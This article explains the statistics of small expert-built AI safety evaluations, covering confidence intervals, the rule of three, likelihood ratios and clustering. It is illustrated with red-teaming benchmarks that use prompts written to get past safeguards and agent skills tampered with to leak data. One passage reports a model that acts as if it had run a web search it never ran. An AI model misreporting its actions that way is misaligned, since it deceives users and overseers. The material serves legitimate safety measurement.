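# What small expert-built safety evaluations can show about rare AI failures

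## What these evaluations are and what they are asked to show

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model does harmful things. The tester gives the model a fixed set of requests or tasks, collects the responses and counts those that fall short of a written standard. Most of the models tested are large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and "agents" that carry out tasks on a computer by running commands and editing files. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and outside researchers run them afterwards.

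Many of the tests are small. Specialists in weapons, medicine or computer security write a few hundred test cases covering dozens of kinds of harm, so each kind gets a handful. The models are very widely used. CTV News reported in 2026 that OpenAI alone has more than a billion active users. Statistics largely determine how much a few hundred cases can show about a product used on that scale, but the statistics depend on how people make the tests.

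### How specialists build one

Building such an evaluation starts with a list of harms. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in unusual detail. The test, built at the data company Scale AI, measures whether models will help someone endanger national security or public safety. Its list of harms draws on existing risk taxonomies and on law; the part on chemical weapons, for instance, is based on a section of the US criminal code and on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The list has three broad domains (weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and crime and fraud), which are divided into ten *categories*, each covering one kind of harm.

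An *item* is one test case, made up of a prompt or task and the standard for grading the response. For FORTRESS, experienced red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) spent about four weeks in spring 2025 probing models from several developers, and wrote single-message prompts designed to get past the safeguards. A second expert reviewed each prompt, and each prompt has a harmless version. For example, one prompt is a request for an updated re-enactment of a famous 1950 robbery in which the thieves get away with it, and the harmless version is a request for only the history. A model that refuses both is avoiding the subject, so its refusals don't show that it is safe.

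Sorting prompts into categories takes some judgment, since a prompt about financing a terrorist group is also about crime. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) recommends aiming each prompt at one specific risk and putting any that overlap in the most relevant category, because counting a risk twice distorts the score. Knight and colleagues instead allow a prompt to have several labels.

The *grader* is the person, model or rule that decides whether a response is a failure. In FORTRESS, experts wrote four to seven yes/no questions for each prompt, such as whether the response names specific precursors for an explosive. Three language models answer each question, and the majority answer counts. A response's harm score is the share of questions answered "yes", and the model's risk score is the average harm score over all prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

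*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on cases where the user's request is innocent, but someone has tampered with the "skill" (a package of instructions and files that an agent loads for a particular job) or with the files around it. After each run, a short program written for that case, rather than a judging model, checks what the agent left behind for evidence such as leaked data or a corrupted memory record.

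The scoring rule can change a response's score a good deal. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) extended the earlier test to Korean and weighted each rubric question from 1 to 3 by severity. Suppose a response earns "yes" on one question of weight 3 and "no" on three questions of weight 1. It scores 25 out of 100 under the original rule and 50 under the weighted rule.

A *failure rate*, the probability that a model's response is unsafe, has a definite value only for specified inputs and a specified grader. Some published scores are not failure rates. A FORTRESS score of 20, for example, could mean that one response in five was wholly harmful or that every response was one-fifth harmful. By contrast, the headline figure in SkillSafetyBench is the share of cases in which the checking program found the unsafe behavior. It ranged from 15.5% to 50.3% across the agents tested.

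### How big they are, and why not bigger

Some of these tests are smaller still. *IatroBench* (2026), for example, has 60 scenarios, all written by a single physician using published guidelines. They cover medical situations where a model's caution conflicts with the right clinical answer.

| Test | Items | Categories | Items per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| IatroBench | 60 | 7 | about 9 on average |
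| SkillSafetyBench | 155 | 30 | 4 to 7 |
| FORTRESS, public set | 500 | 10 | 9 to 87 |
| ROK-FORTRESS | 1,235 | 4 broad domains | 94 to 389 |
| Running example | 300 | 30 | 10 |

The last row is an invented test used as the example throughout. It has 300 items, in 30 categories of 10, and each item is graded safe or unsafe. It has as many categories as SkillSafetyBench and about twice as many items, so it is not unfairly small.

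Expert labor limits how many test cases these evaluations contain. Knight and colleagues note that a human red teamer may need hours to find a single vulnerability, and experts must check cases as well as write them. Three experts independently reviewed each of the 155 cases in SkillSafetyBench, for a total of 465 reviews. For *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, an average of 4.5 clinicians answered each question without seeing one another's answers. At that rate, a 300-item test would need 1,350 expert answers before anyone graded a model. The same pattern appears outside safety. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites FrontierMath, for which more than 60 mathematicians produced about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

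One way to make these evaluations larger is to hire many more experts. HealthBench, a test of medical answers, has 5,000 conversations with grading criteria written by 262 physicians, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). Few groups can assemble a panel that large.

The other approach is to have models write the items. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) produced 3,489 items this way, under 84 labels. People checked samples and passed 324 of 336 prompts and 251 of 252 rubrics, which weakens the case for writing everything by hand. But the same model writes the rubrics and grades the responses, so it can miss the same harm at both stages. There are also only about 42 items per label.

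### Four questions, one score

People use the score from such a test to answer four questions: how often the model fails, whether it is safer than another model, which categories it is weak in, and what will happen when the public uses it.

A little notation shows how far apart these are. Write *p*₁ to *p*₃₀ for the model's failure rates in the 30 categories of the running example. With ten items in each, the overall failure rate is the plain average:

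*P* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*₃₀) / 30

A comparison of models A and B concerns the difference *P*(A) − *P*(B). The search for weak categories concerns each *p* separately, with ten items to go on. The rate in real use is another quantity altogether:

*U* = *w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂ + … + *w*₃₀*q*₃₀ + (failures of kinds that the test leaves out)

The test does not provide the share of all real requests that fall in each category (*w*) or the failure rate on those requests as users actually phrase them (*q*).

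Two hypothetical models could each fail 10 of the 300 items, a rate of 3.3%, in very different ways. Model A fails one item in each of ten categories, while model B fails all ten items in a single category. Their totals are the same, but only B has a category with no working safeguard. Now suppose that A's ten categories make up 1% of real requests and B's one category makes up 1 request in 100,000. If the test's rates held in use, A would fail once in 1,000 requests and B once in 100,000. A would fail a hundred times as often, but many people would still rather release it if B's category were nerve agents.

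The question "how often does this model fail?" is ambiguous. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes performance on the exact questions in a benchmark from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Uncertainty about the population is larger because the benchmark contains only a sample of it. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark while the evidence is too weak to show whether they differ on the population. Safety teams nearly always care about the population, because nobody expects an attacker to use one of the benchmark's prompts word for word.

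Leaderboards are meant to compare models. On Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, which now uses 1,010 prompts, OpenAI's GPT 6.2 Astra has a risk score of 13.43 ± 1.35 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has 15.60 ± 1.92. The ranges overlap, but showing that the models are equally safe would require a calculation on the difference between their scores. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a medical research benchmark, leaves models unranked when their scores lie closer together than the smallest difference it could detect. Error margins also don't capture bias in how the prompts were written. Knight and colleagues warn that prompts written to defeat particular models are unfair to those models and their near relatives, so they wrote prompts against models from several developers to limit the bias.

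Category scores are based on the least data. In the 2025 FORTRESS results, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.57 on illegal weapons, which suggests a very strong safeguard, but the category has only nine prompts. The scores for those prompts add up to about 32, a third of the score for one fully harmful response. A single bad answer to a tenth prompt could have more than tripled the category score. Knight and colleagues list thin data in niche areas among the limitations.

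Experts choose items for these evaluations by looking for prompts that make models fail. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call such a set of prompts a "deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs" and argue that scores on it may track behavior after release poorly. They still regard such tests as crucial for stress-testing, which seems right, because a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon proves that the failure is possible, even if people rarely send one like it.

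### Two meanings of "coverage"

The word "coverage" is common in this field and has two unrelated meanings. Williams and colleagues use it to mean *risk coverage*, or whether a test's items include the full range of uses that could lead to misbehavior. Bowyer and colleagues use it to mean *interval coverage*, or how often a confidence interval captures the true value over many repeated tests. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that should capture the true value 95% of the time. If ranges labeled 95% capture it in only 90 of 100 repetitions, their interval coverage is 90%, and the error bars are too short.

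A test can have accurate error bars but cover the known harms poorly, or the reverse. For example, three hundred items about chemical weapons might give an accurate error bar for that category but no information about fraud, while a test with thirty well-chosen categories might represent the known harms fairly but have error bars that are much too narrow.

### Why rare failures are the hard case

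Much of the worry about AI models concerns *long-tail risks*, the many kinds of failure that are each rare in use, some of them severe. A model that fails once in 100,000 requests would fail about 10,000 times over a billion requests. ChatGPT was handling 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape*, so it received a billion in less than ten hours.

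A random sample of 300 requests from the same traffic would contain an average of 300 ÷ 100,000, or 0.003, failures. The chance of seeing at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)³⁰⁰, or about 0.3%. About 997 out of 1,000 such tests would therefore find no failures, and their results would look the same as those from testing a model that never fails.

Small evaluations can miss even failures that are not extremely rare. Williams and colleagues describe "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. In real ChatGPT traffic with GPT-5.4, their graders found it 35.2 times per 100,000 sampled responses. A random sample of 300 responses would miss it about nine times in ten. They also imagine a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which even a simulation of a million conversations would probably not contain.

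The best argument for letting experts pick the items is that random requests would almost never produce a failure, while prompts built to provoke one often do. In the 2025 results for FORTRESS, risk scores ranged from 14 to 78. But estimating the failure rate in use from the rate on chosen prompts requires knowing how often users send comparable prompts and how much harder the chosen prompts are than the ones users send, and the 300 graded responses don't provide either number.

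## How precisely a few hundred items measure one failure rate

Suppose a model fails 3 of the 300 items in the running example. The observed failure rate is 1%, but a second set of 300 items by the same specialists would probably give a different count. Standard statistical methods can estimate how far the true rate may lie from 1%, provided the items are *independent draws*. This means that each item is a random pick from the large population of items the specialists could have written, and that the result on one item gives no information about the result on another. Real items often share an author or a template, which makes the true uncertainty larger than the calculated uncertainty.

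Write *p* for the model's true failure rate on such items. The chance of exactly *x* failures in *n* items is

C(*n*, *x*) × *p*^*x* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *x*)

where C(*n*, *x*) is the number of ways to choose which *x* items fail. A model with a true rate of 1% has a 23% chance of failing exactly three items out of 300. It has a 5% chance of failing none and an 8% chance of failing six or more, so one observed score is compatible with a fairly wide range of true rates.

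### The textbook interval

Introductory textbooks usually teach an interval that treats the observed rate as if it followed a bell curve, or normal distribution. With *p̂* for the observed rate, the 95% interval is

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how far observed rates typically fall from the true rate. The middle 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its center. For 3 failures in 300, the standard error is 0.57 percentage points and the interval runs from −0.1% to 2.1%, although a failure rate cannot be negative. For 0 failures in 300, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 300 passes do not prove that the model never fails.

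The interval's poor coverage is a bigger problem than its negative part, which is easy to cut off. If the true rate is 1%, a nominal 95% interval from 300 items contains it only about 80% of the time. The interval misses the true rate when the model fails no items (a 5% chance) or exactly one (a 15% chance), since even with one failure its upper end is only 0.99%.

Near misses of this kind make coverage jump as the number of items changes. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated the exact coverage for a true rate of 0.5%, which is 94.5% with 591 items and 79.2% with 592. The interval around a single failure just reaches 0.5% with 591 items and falls just short with 592. They also point out that for any fixed number of items, coverage falls toward zero as the true rate does.

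McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, give figures for about 600 items, twice the size of the running example. The normal interval contains the true rate 93.1% of the time when that rate is 1%, 45.2% when it is 0.1%, and 5.8% when it is 0.01%. The figures are low for rare failures because a test that finds no failures yields an interval of zero width at 0%, which excludes the true rate. At a true rate of 0.1%, about 55% of tests this size find no failures.

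Textbooks commonly advise using the normal interval only when the expected number of failures is at least 5, or at least 10. Brown and colleagues object that nobody can check this condition, because the expected number depends on the unknown failure rate. They also show that even when the expected number is at least 5, coverage can still drop to 87.5% or lower, however many items there are.

### Three intervals that hold up better

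The *Wilson interval* changes one step of the textbook method. The normal interval computes the standard error from the observed rate, which is why it collapses when that rate is zero. Wilson's version considers each candidate value of *p* in turn, computes the standard error that this value would imply, and keeps the value if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors:

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

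Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in *p*, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 3 failures in 300, this gives an interval of 0.3% to 2.9%. Its center is about 1.6%, above the observed 1%, which is reasonable because the true rate can be further above 1% than below it. For no failures in 300, the upper end simplifies to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), or 1.3%.

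The *Clopper-Pearson interval* does without the bell curve and uses the exact chances of each count. Its upper end is the rate at which a result as low as the observed one would have only a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the rate at which a result as high as the observed one would have only a 2.5% chance. In symbols, the two ends solve

Σ (from *k* = 0 to *x*) C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) = 0.025 for the upper end

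Σ (from *k* = *x* to *n*) C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) = 0.025 for the lower end

When *x* is 0, the lower end is simply 0. Software finds the solutions instantly.

The *Beta-posterior interval* is a Bayesian method that starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of *p* (the prior) and updates it with the results. The Beta distribution is convenient because its two parameters, *a* and *b*, act like counts of earlier failures and passes. After *x* failures in *n* items, a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior becomes a Beta(*a* + *x*, *b* + *n* − *x*) posterior. If all rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely beforehand, *a* and *b* are both 1, and 3 failures in 300 give Beta(4, 298). The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of that distribution. Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside it. Many readers wrongly interpret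 an ordinary confidence interval this way.

| 95% interval | 3 failures in 300 | 0 failures in 300 | How often it contains a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −0.13% to 2.13% | 0% to 0% | 80% |
| Wilson | 0.34% to 2.90% | 0% to 1.26% | 97% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.21% to 2.89% | 0% to 1.22% | 99% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 0.36% to 2.88% | 0.01% to 1.22% | 97% |

None of these intervals contains the true failure rate exactly 95% of the time. Failure counts are whole numbers, so coverage changes in steps, and *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) notes that no ordinary interval can avoid this. The paper calls Clopper-Pearson unnecessarily conservative because it guarantees at least 95% coverage and usually exceeds it. For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or a Bayesian interval with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior.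 For larger samples, they suggest adding two failures and two passes to the results and then applying the textbook formula, which is easy to do by hand. For 3 failures in 300 items, this gives an interval of 0.2% to 3.1%.

For the running example, the choice among the better methods barely matters. The upper ends of their intervals differ by at most 0.02 percentage points when there are three failures, and the upper end is what a safety team cares about.

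A published result has an interval of the same width. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, cited in Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reported that on 4 of 328 held-out prompts the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.33% to 3.09%. This is a rate per prompt, with five responses sampled for each, so it may differ from the rate for the single responses users receive. In nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harmful-response rate reported with both the exact number of failures and the exact number of trials, which readers need to compute these intervals.

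### Testing the intervals by simulation

Bowyer and colleagues checked these methods on simulated evaluations, where the true rate is known. They drew 100 true success rates at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. For each rate they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for 80,000 sets in all. They computed each kind of interval on each set and measured its coverage, which is how often it contained the true rate. Repeating the simulation five times with different random seeds changed the coverage by about a tenth of a percentage point.

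At 100 items, 95% normal intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. They did worse on smaller sets, as did bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed results thousands of times. If a test has no failures, every resample has none either, so the bootstrap interval, like the normal one, has zero width. Wilson and Beta-posterior intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at all four sizes.

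Coverage of 92.5% instead of 95% is probably harmless for many capability benchmarks, but it overstates how well the normal interval works for rare failures. Most of the simulated models had success rates well away from 0 and 1, where the bell curve fits well, while safety evaluations often produce failure rates of a few percent or less. With 100 items and a true failure rate of 1%, an exact calculation shows that the normal interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time.

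The uniform prior can also make Bayesian intervals too wide. This happened when Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from narrower ranges than the prior assumed, although the excess width shrank quickly as the number of items grew. They accept that the normal interval works when its assumptions hold, but argue for dropping it because the alternatives are about as easy to compute, perform no worse on large tests and do much better on small ones.

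### Precision relative to the rate

No choice of formula changes how little information three failures carry. The Wilson interval for 3 in 300 spans a factor of more than eight, from roughly 1 failure in 290 items to 1 in 35. McGrath and Burke argue that for rare events the margin of error should be judged as a fraction of the rate, and they recommend a margin between 10% and 50% of it. With *m* for that fraction, the normal formula gives the number of items needed:

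*n* ≈ 1.96² × (1 − *p*) / (*m*² × *p*)

Even the loosest margin they recommend, plus or minus half the true failure rate, requires about 1,500 items at a rate of 1%, 15,000 at 0.1% and 150,000 at 0.01%. A test with 300 items reaches this margin only for failure rates of about 5% or more. If a model fails one item in five, a test of that size can measure its failure rate to within about 4.5 percentage points, which is good enough for many purposes.

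### What no failures in 300 items means

As models improve, more tests end in a *clean result*, with no failures at all. The upper bound on the failure rate then takes two lines to derive. A model with failure rate *p* passes one item with probability 1 − *p* and passes all *n* with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If none of 300 items produces a failure, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99%. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit in the table is 1.22% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no failures, the estimate is zero and the true rate can't be lower, so many people allow the full 5% chance of error at the upper end.

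The bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The approximation is good even for fairly small samples. At *n* = 20 it gives 15%, while the exact bound is 14%.

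Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule of three to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. The data were compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series. The rule gives 12 in 100 for a series of only 25 patients. Eypasch called it premature or even irresponsible to declare an operation the method of choice based on one such series.

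In *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*, Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) state the rule in a way that is harder to misread. If no events occur among *n* patients, three events among the next *n* would be quite possible. Similarly, a safety team that finds no failures in 300 items could well find three in another 300.

An unsafe model can pass a 300-item evaluation by luck. The chance that it produces no failures is 4.9% if its true failure rate is 1%, 74% if the rate is 0.1%, and 97% if the rate is 0.01%. To bring that chance below 5%, a tester needs 299 items for a rate of 1% and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%. The running example, with 300 items, is therefore just large enough to meet this standard for failures that happen once in 100 items, but only about a tenth of the size needed for failures that happen once in 1,000.

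Larger public tests have the same problem at somewhat lower failure rates. Kaur calculates that a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would show no failures 59% of the time on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. On the largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's review, which has 2,100 items, the model would still show no failures 12% of the time.

### A bound is not an estimate

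The 0.99% bound is the highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean result, and using it as the expected rate would be a mistake. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) illustrates the difference with an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An established dye for X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. A new dye has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8% for the new dye, twelve times the known risk of the old one. Neither that bound nor the observed rate of zero is a sensible basis for choosing between the two dyes.

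Winkler and colleagues prefer to start from what doctors already believe. Suppose doctors expect the new dye to be about as risky as the old one and are 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the estimated risk falls to 0.022%, and doctors can be 95% sure that the true risk is below 0.11%.

Unlike the bound, which depends only on the items, this answer depends heavily on the prior, even when the prior is designed to express ignorance. After a clean result on 300 items, a uniform prior puts the 95th percentile of the failure rate at 0.99%. The prior with *a* and *b* set to 0.5, which statisticians also regard as neutral, gives 0.64%. The figure approaches zero as *a* and *b* do. Winkler and colleagues conclude that an analyst should think hard about the prior, since a symmetrical one implies a 50% chance that the event happens more than half the time.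 Bowyer and colleagues are warier of specific priors, because the information behind them is often missing or unreliable. For AI models, their caution seems right when the results are meant to persuade outsiders, because a developer confident in its own safeguards could choose a prior that makes almost any clean result look excellent.

Using a bound in further calculations can also mislead. The daughter of one of the three statisticians was the first newborn to test positive in a trial screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affected about 1 baby in 250,000. Her chance of having it was just under 2% when calculated with the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-alarm rate, and 5.3% with the average rate from a carefully chosen prior. The bound was a cautious estimate of false alarms, but it made the illness look less likely than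 it was. An AI company could make the same error with a monitoring system that has raised no false alarms in 300 trials. If the company assumes a false-alarm rate of 1%, it could take a real alarm too lightly.

### How far a clean result should move belief

Another way to judge a clean result is to ask how much it should change someone's mind. Take two possible failure rates, *p*(high), which would be unacceptable, and *p*(low), which would be acceptable. The *likelihood ratio* is the chance of the result under the high rate divided by its chance under the low rate. For a clean result on *n* items it is

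[(1 − *p*(high)) / (1 − *p*(low))]^*n*

By Bayes' rule, the odds in favor of the high rate after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio near 1 barely changes them.

Kaur applies this to safety evaluations, usually setting the low rate at half the high one. If none of 300 items fails, the ratio for 1% against 0.5% is 0.22, so someone who started at even odds should now put the probability of the higher rate at 18%. For 0.1% against 0.05%, the ratio is 0.86 and the probability falls from 50% to 46%. For 0.01% against 0.005%, the ratio is 0.985 and the probability barely changes.

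A single failure can be scored against the same pair of rates. The ratio for exactly one failure in *n* items is

[*p*(high) / *p*(low)] × [(1 − *p*(high)) / (1 − *p*(low))]^(*n* − 1)

| Rates compared, on 300 items | Clean result shifts the odds | One failure shifts the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% against 0.5% | 4.5 times toward the low rate | 2.3 times toward the low rate |
| 0.1% against 0.05% | 1.2 times toward the low rate | 1.7 times toward the high rate |
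| 0.01% against 0.005% | 1.02 times toward the low rate | 1.97 times toward the high rate |
| 1% against 0.01% | 20 times toward the low rate | 5 times toward the high rate |

In the top row, even a failure counts in the model's favor, because a model with a 1% failure rate would fail three items on average and a model with a 0.5% rate would fail one or two, so a single failure fits the lower rate better. Failures are common enough at these rates that a test with none would be surprising, and therefore strong evidence for the lower rate. When failures are very rare, nearly every test has none whichever rate is true, so a test without failures is weak evidence. A failure is then unlikely under both rates but twice as likely under the higher one, so it roughly doubles the odds that the higher rate is the true one.

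Somewhere between these cases a clean result and a single failure carry equal weight. For small rates, the logarithm of the clean-result ratio is about −*n*(*p*(high) − *p*(low)). The logarithm for one failure is the same quantity plus ln(*p*(high)/*p*(low)). The two are equal in size and opposite in direction when

ln(*p*(high)/*p*(low)) = 2*n*(*p*(high) − *p*(low))

If the low rate is half the high one, one observed failure and a clean result are equally strong evidence when *p*(high) ≈ 0.69/*n*, or about 0.23% for 300 items. The failure is stronger evidence below that rate, and the clean result is stronger above it. Kaur puts this threshold at 0.13% for a test of 520 items, so a larger test extends the range of rates for which a clean result is the stronger evidence.

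The crossing depends on which two rates are compared, and it moves up to about 0.43% if the low rate is a tenth of the high one. In the table, a single failure is evidence for the 1% rate when the alternative is 0.01%, but evidence against it when the alternative is 0.5%. Anyone quoting a likelihood ratio should therefore state both rates, preferably before the test. Whatever lower rate is the alternative, a clean result on 300 items divides the odds on a 0.1% failure rate by at most 1.35, which is the figure when the alternative is a model that never fails.

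Kaur also separates this comparison from the question of whether a model can produce a harmful output at all. A failure that others can reproduce is nearly decisive evidence that it can, while a clean result is almost no evidence that it can't. Comparing the strength of the evidence from such a failure with the weak ratio for a clean result would be misleading, because the two numbers apply to different questions and failures would look vastly more informative.

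### Are small tests worthless?

Kaur argues that some critics overcorrect when they conclude from results like these that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and responds with a table of the claims a clean result can support. Each entry is the number of independent items needed. For claims about odds, the acceptable rate is half the rate at the top of the column.

| Claim after a clean result | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
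|---|---|---|---|---|
| An upper bound on the rate, at 95% confidence | any | any | any | any |
| Odds shift 2 times toward safety | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this rate had under a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds shift 10 times toward safety | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift 100 times toward safety | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

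With 300 items, a tester can make the first three claims about a rate of 1%. For the rarer rates, the tester can state only the upper bound, which is 0.99% regardless of the column. Each column heading is the rate that would be unacceptable, which someone has to choose because the test can't determine it. The figures also depend on comparing each rate with half that rate. If the comparison is between 1% and 0.01%, a tenfold shift in the odds takes 232 items instead of 458.

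Kaur derives the required shift from the harm of releasing an unsafe model relative to the harm of an unnecessary delay. A regulator who considers the unsafe release 100 times worse, and who starts from even odds, needs a 100-fold shift. For a failure rate of 1%, that takes 915 items, which a well-funded team could write. For a rate of 0.01%, it takes 92,097, which is more than any panel of specialists will write.

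Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the central bound dates from 1983. The paper also uses assumed failure rates, because published estimates for leading models are sparse. Neither point weakens the argument much. The required number of items is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so a small error in an assumed rate doesn't change whether an evaluation has enough items to support a claim when the margin is a factor of ten or a hundred.

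The objection is also wrong about models that fail often. In SkillSafetyBench, the test of agents with tampered files, the lowest failure rate was 15.5% (Wilson interval about 11% to 22%) and the highest was 50.3% (about 43% to 58%). That test was half the size of the running example, and it was enough to show that the worst agent had a serious problem. If a model's true failure rate is 5%, it has about a 1 in 5 million chance of passing every item in a test of 300 independent items.

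Testers can strengthen a clean result without writing more items. The likelihood ratio uses failure rates on the tester's own prompts, and skilled testers can raise those rates. In Kaur's invented example, an expert runs a campaign, which is a series of attempts that adapts each prompt to the last response. The campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, so if it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. If the unsafe model failed on 0.1% of fixed prompts and the acceptable one on 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 fixed prompts without a failure to raise the odds as much.

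How much a failed campaign shows about a model's safety depends on the gap between the campaign's success rates against unsafe and acceptable models. If it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, its failure raises the odds that a model is acceptable by a factor of only 1.5, because the campaign breaks most models of either kind. Few developers report either rate. Measuring the rate for unsafe models requires a model already known to be unsafe, and the rate for acceptable models is even harder to measure. A campaign also counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, so a tester who counts a hundred linked attempts as a hundred items greatly overstates the evidence.

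The critics of this kind of test are right about the rarest failures. Kaur calculates that if 100,000 fixed, independent items is the most anyone could run, a clean result can't shift the odds even twofold for failures rarer than about 1 in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular weapons category has a failure rate that low, since nobody has measured those rates well. If one does, a developer would need stronger ways of provoking failures, or evidence that doesn't depend on counting them.

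## When items resemble one another

The intervals and bounds so far assume that items are independent, but specialists rarely write them that way. An expert who finds a disguise that gets past a model's safeguards will often write several prompts around it. If the disguise fails against another model in one prompt, it will probably fail in the next, so the second prompt adds less information than one based on a new idea would. Jin and colleagues built the 155 cases in SkillSafetyBench, their test of agents with tampered files, on only 47 tasks.

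### The design effect

Statisticians call a group of related items a *cluster*. The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, measures how alike the results within a cluster are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). It equals the share of total variance that lies between clusters.

Suppose a test has *n* items in clusters of *m*, and a single result has variance σ². If the items were independent, the number of failures in a cluster would have variance *m*σ². Correlation adds ρσ² for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of items, which gives

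*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² = *m*σ² × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*. The variance of the overall failure rate grows by the same factor. Dividing the number of items by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent items that would be equally precise:

*n*(eff) = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

At ρ = 0 every item counts in full, and at ρ = 1 each cluster counts as one item.

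SkillSafetyBench has about 3.3 cases per task. If we assume for illustration that ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 2.3 × 0.5 = 2.15, and the 155 cases are equivalent to about 72 independent ones. They would be equivalent to 126 if ρ were 0.1 and 51 if it were 0.9. With 72 independent cases, the Wilson interval for the lowest failure rate, 15.5%, would widen from 11–22% to roughly 9–26%.

Clean results need a slightly different calculation. Suppose that the ten items in each category of the running example come from two templates with five variants each, and that ρ is again 0.5. The design effect is 3, so the 300 items count as 100, and the upper bound after a clean result would rise from 0.99% to 2.95%. But Kaur warns that using an effective sample size in a binomial formula is only a rough approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate,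 drawn from a Beta distribution. With ρ = 0.5, the chance that a template produces no failures in five items is then

(1 − *p*)(1 − *p*/2)(1 − *p*/3)(1 − *p*/4)(1 − *p*/5)

Raising this to the 60th power, for 60 templates, and setting the result equal to 5% gives a bound of 2.2% on the failure rate, the same as from 136 independent items. The 300 items are therefore equivalent to 100 independent items for measuring the failure rate and 136 for bounding it when none of them fail. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) gives an example with a larger difference, in which the same 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for the 95th percentile.

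### Which groups matter

Items can be grouped in many ways, such as by author, template, topic or length, and results may be correlated within any of these groups. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that correlation alone is a poor reason to adjust. For sampled data, adjusting is justified when the population contains clusters missing from the sample.

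By that rule, the 30 categories in the running example need no adjustment if they are the complete list of harms the test is meant to cover, because a repeat of the test would use the same 30. Templates need an adjustment because another specialist would invent different ones, and so will attackers. The same applies to authors and to the tasks underlying agent tests.

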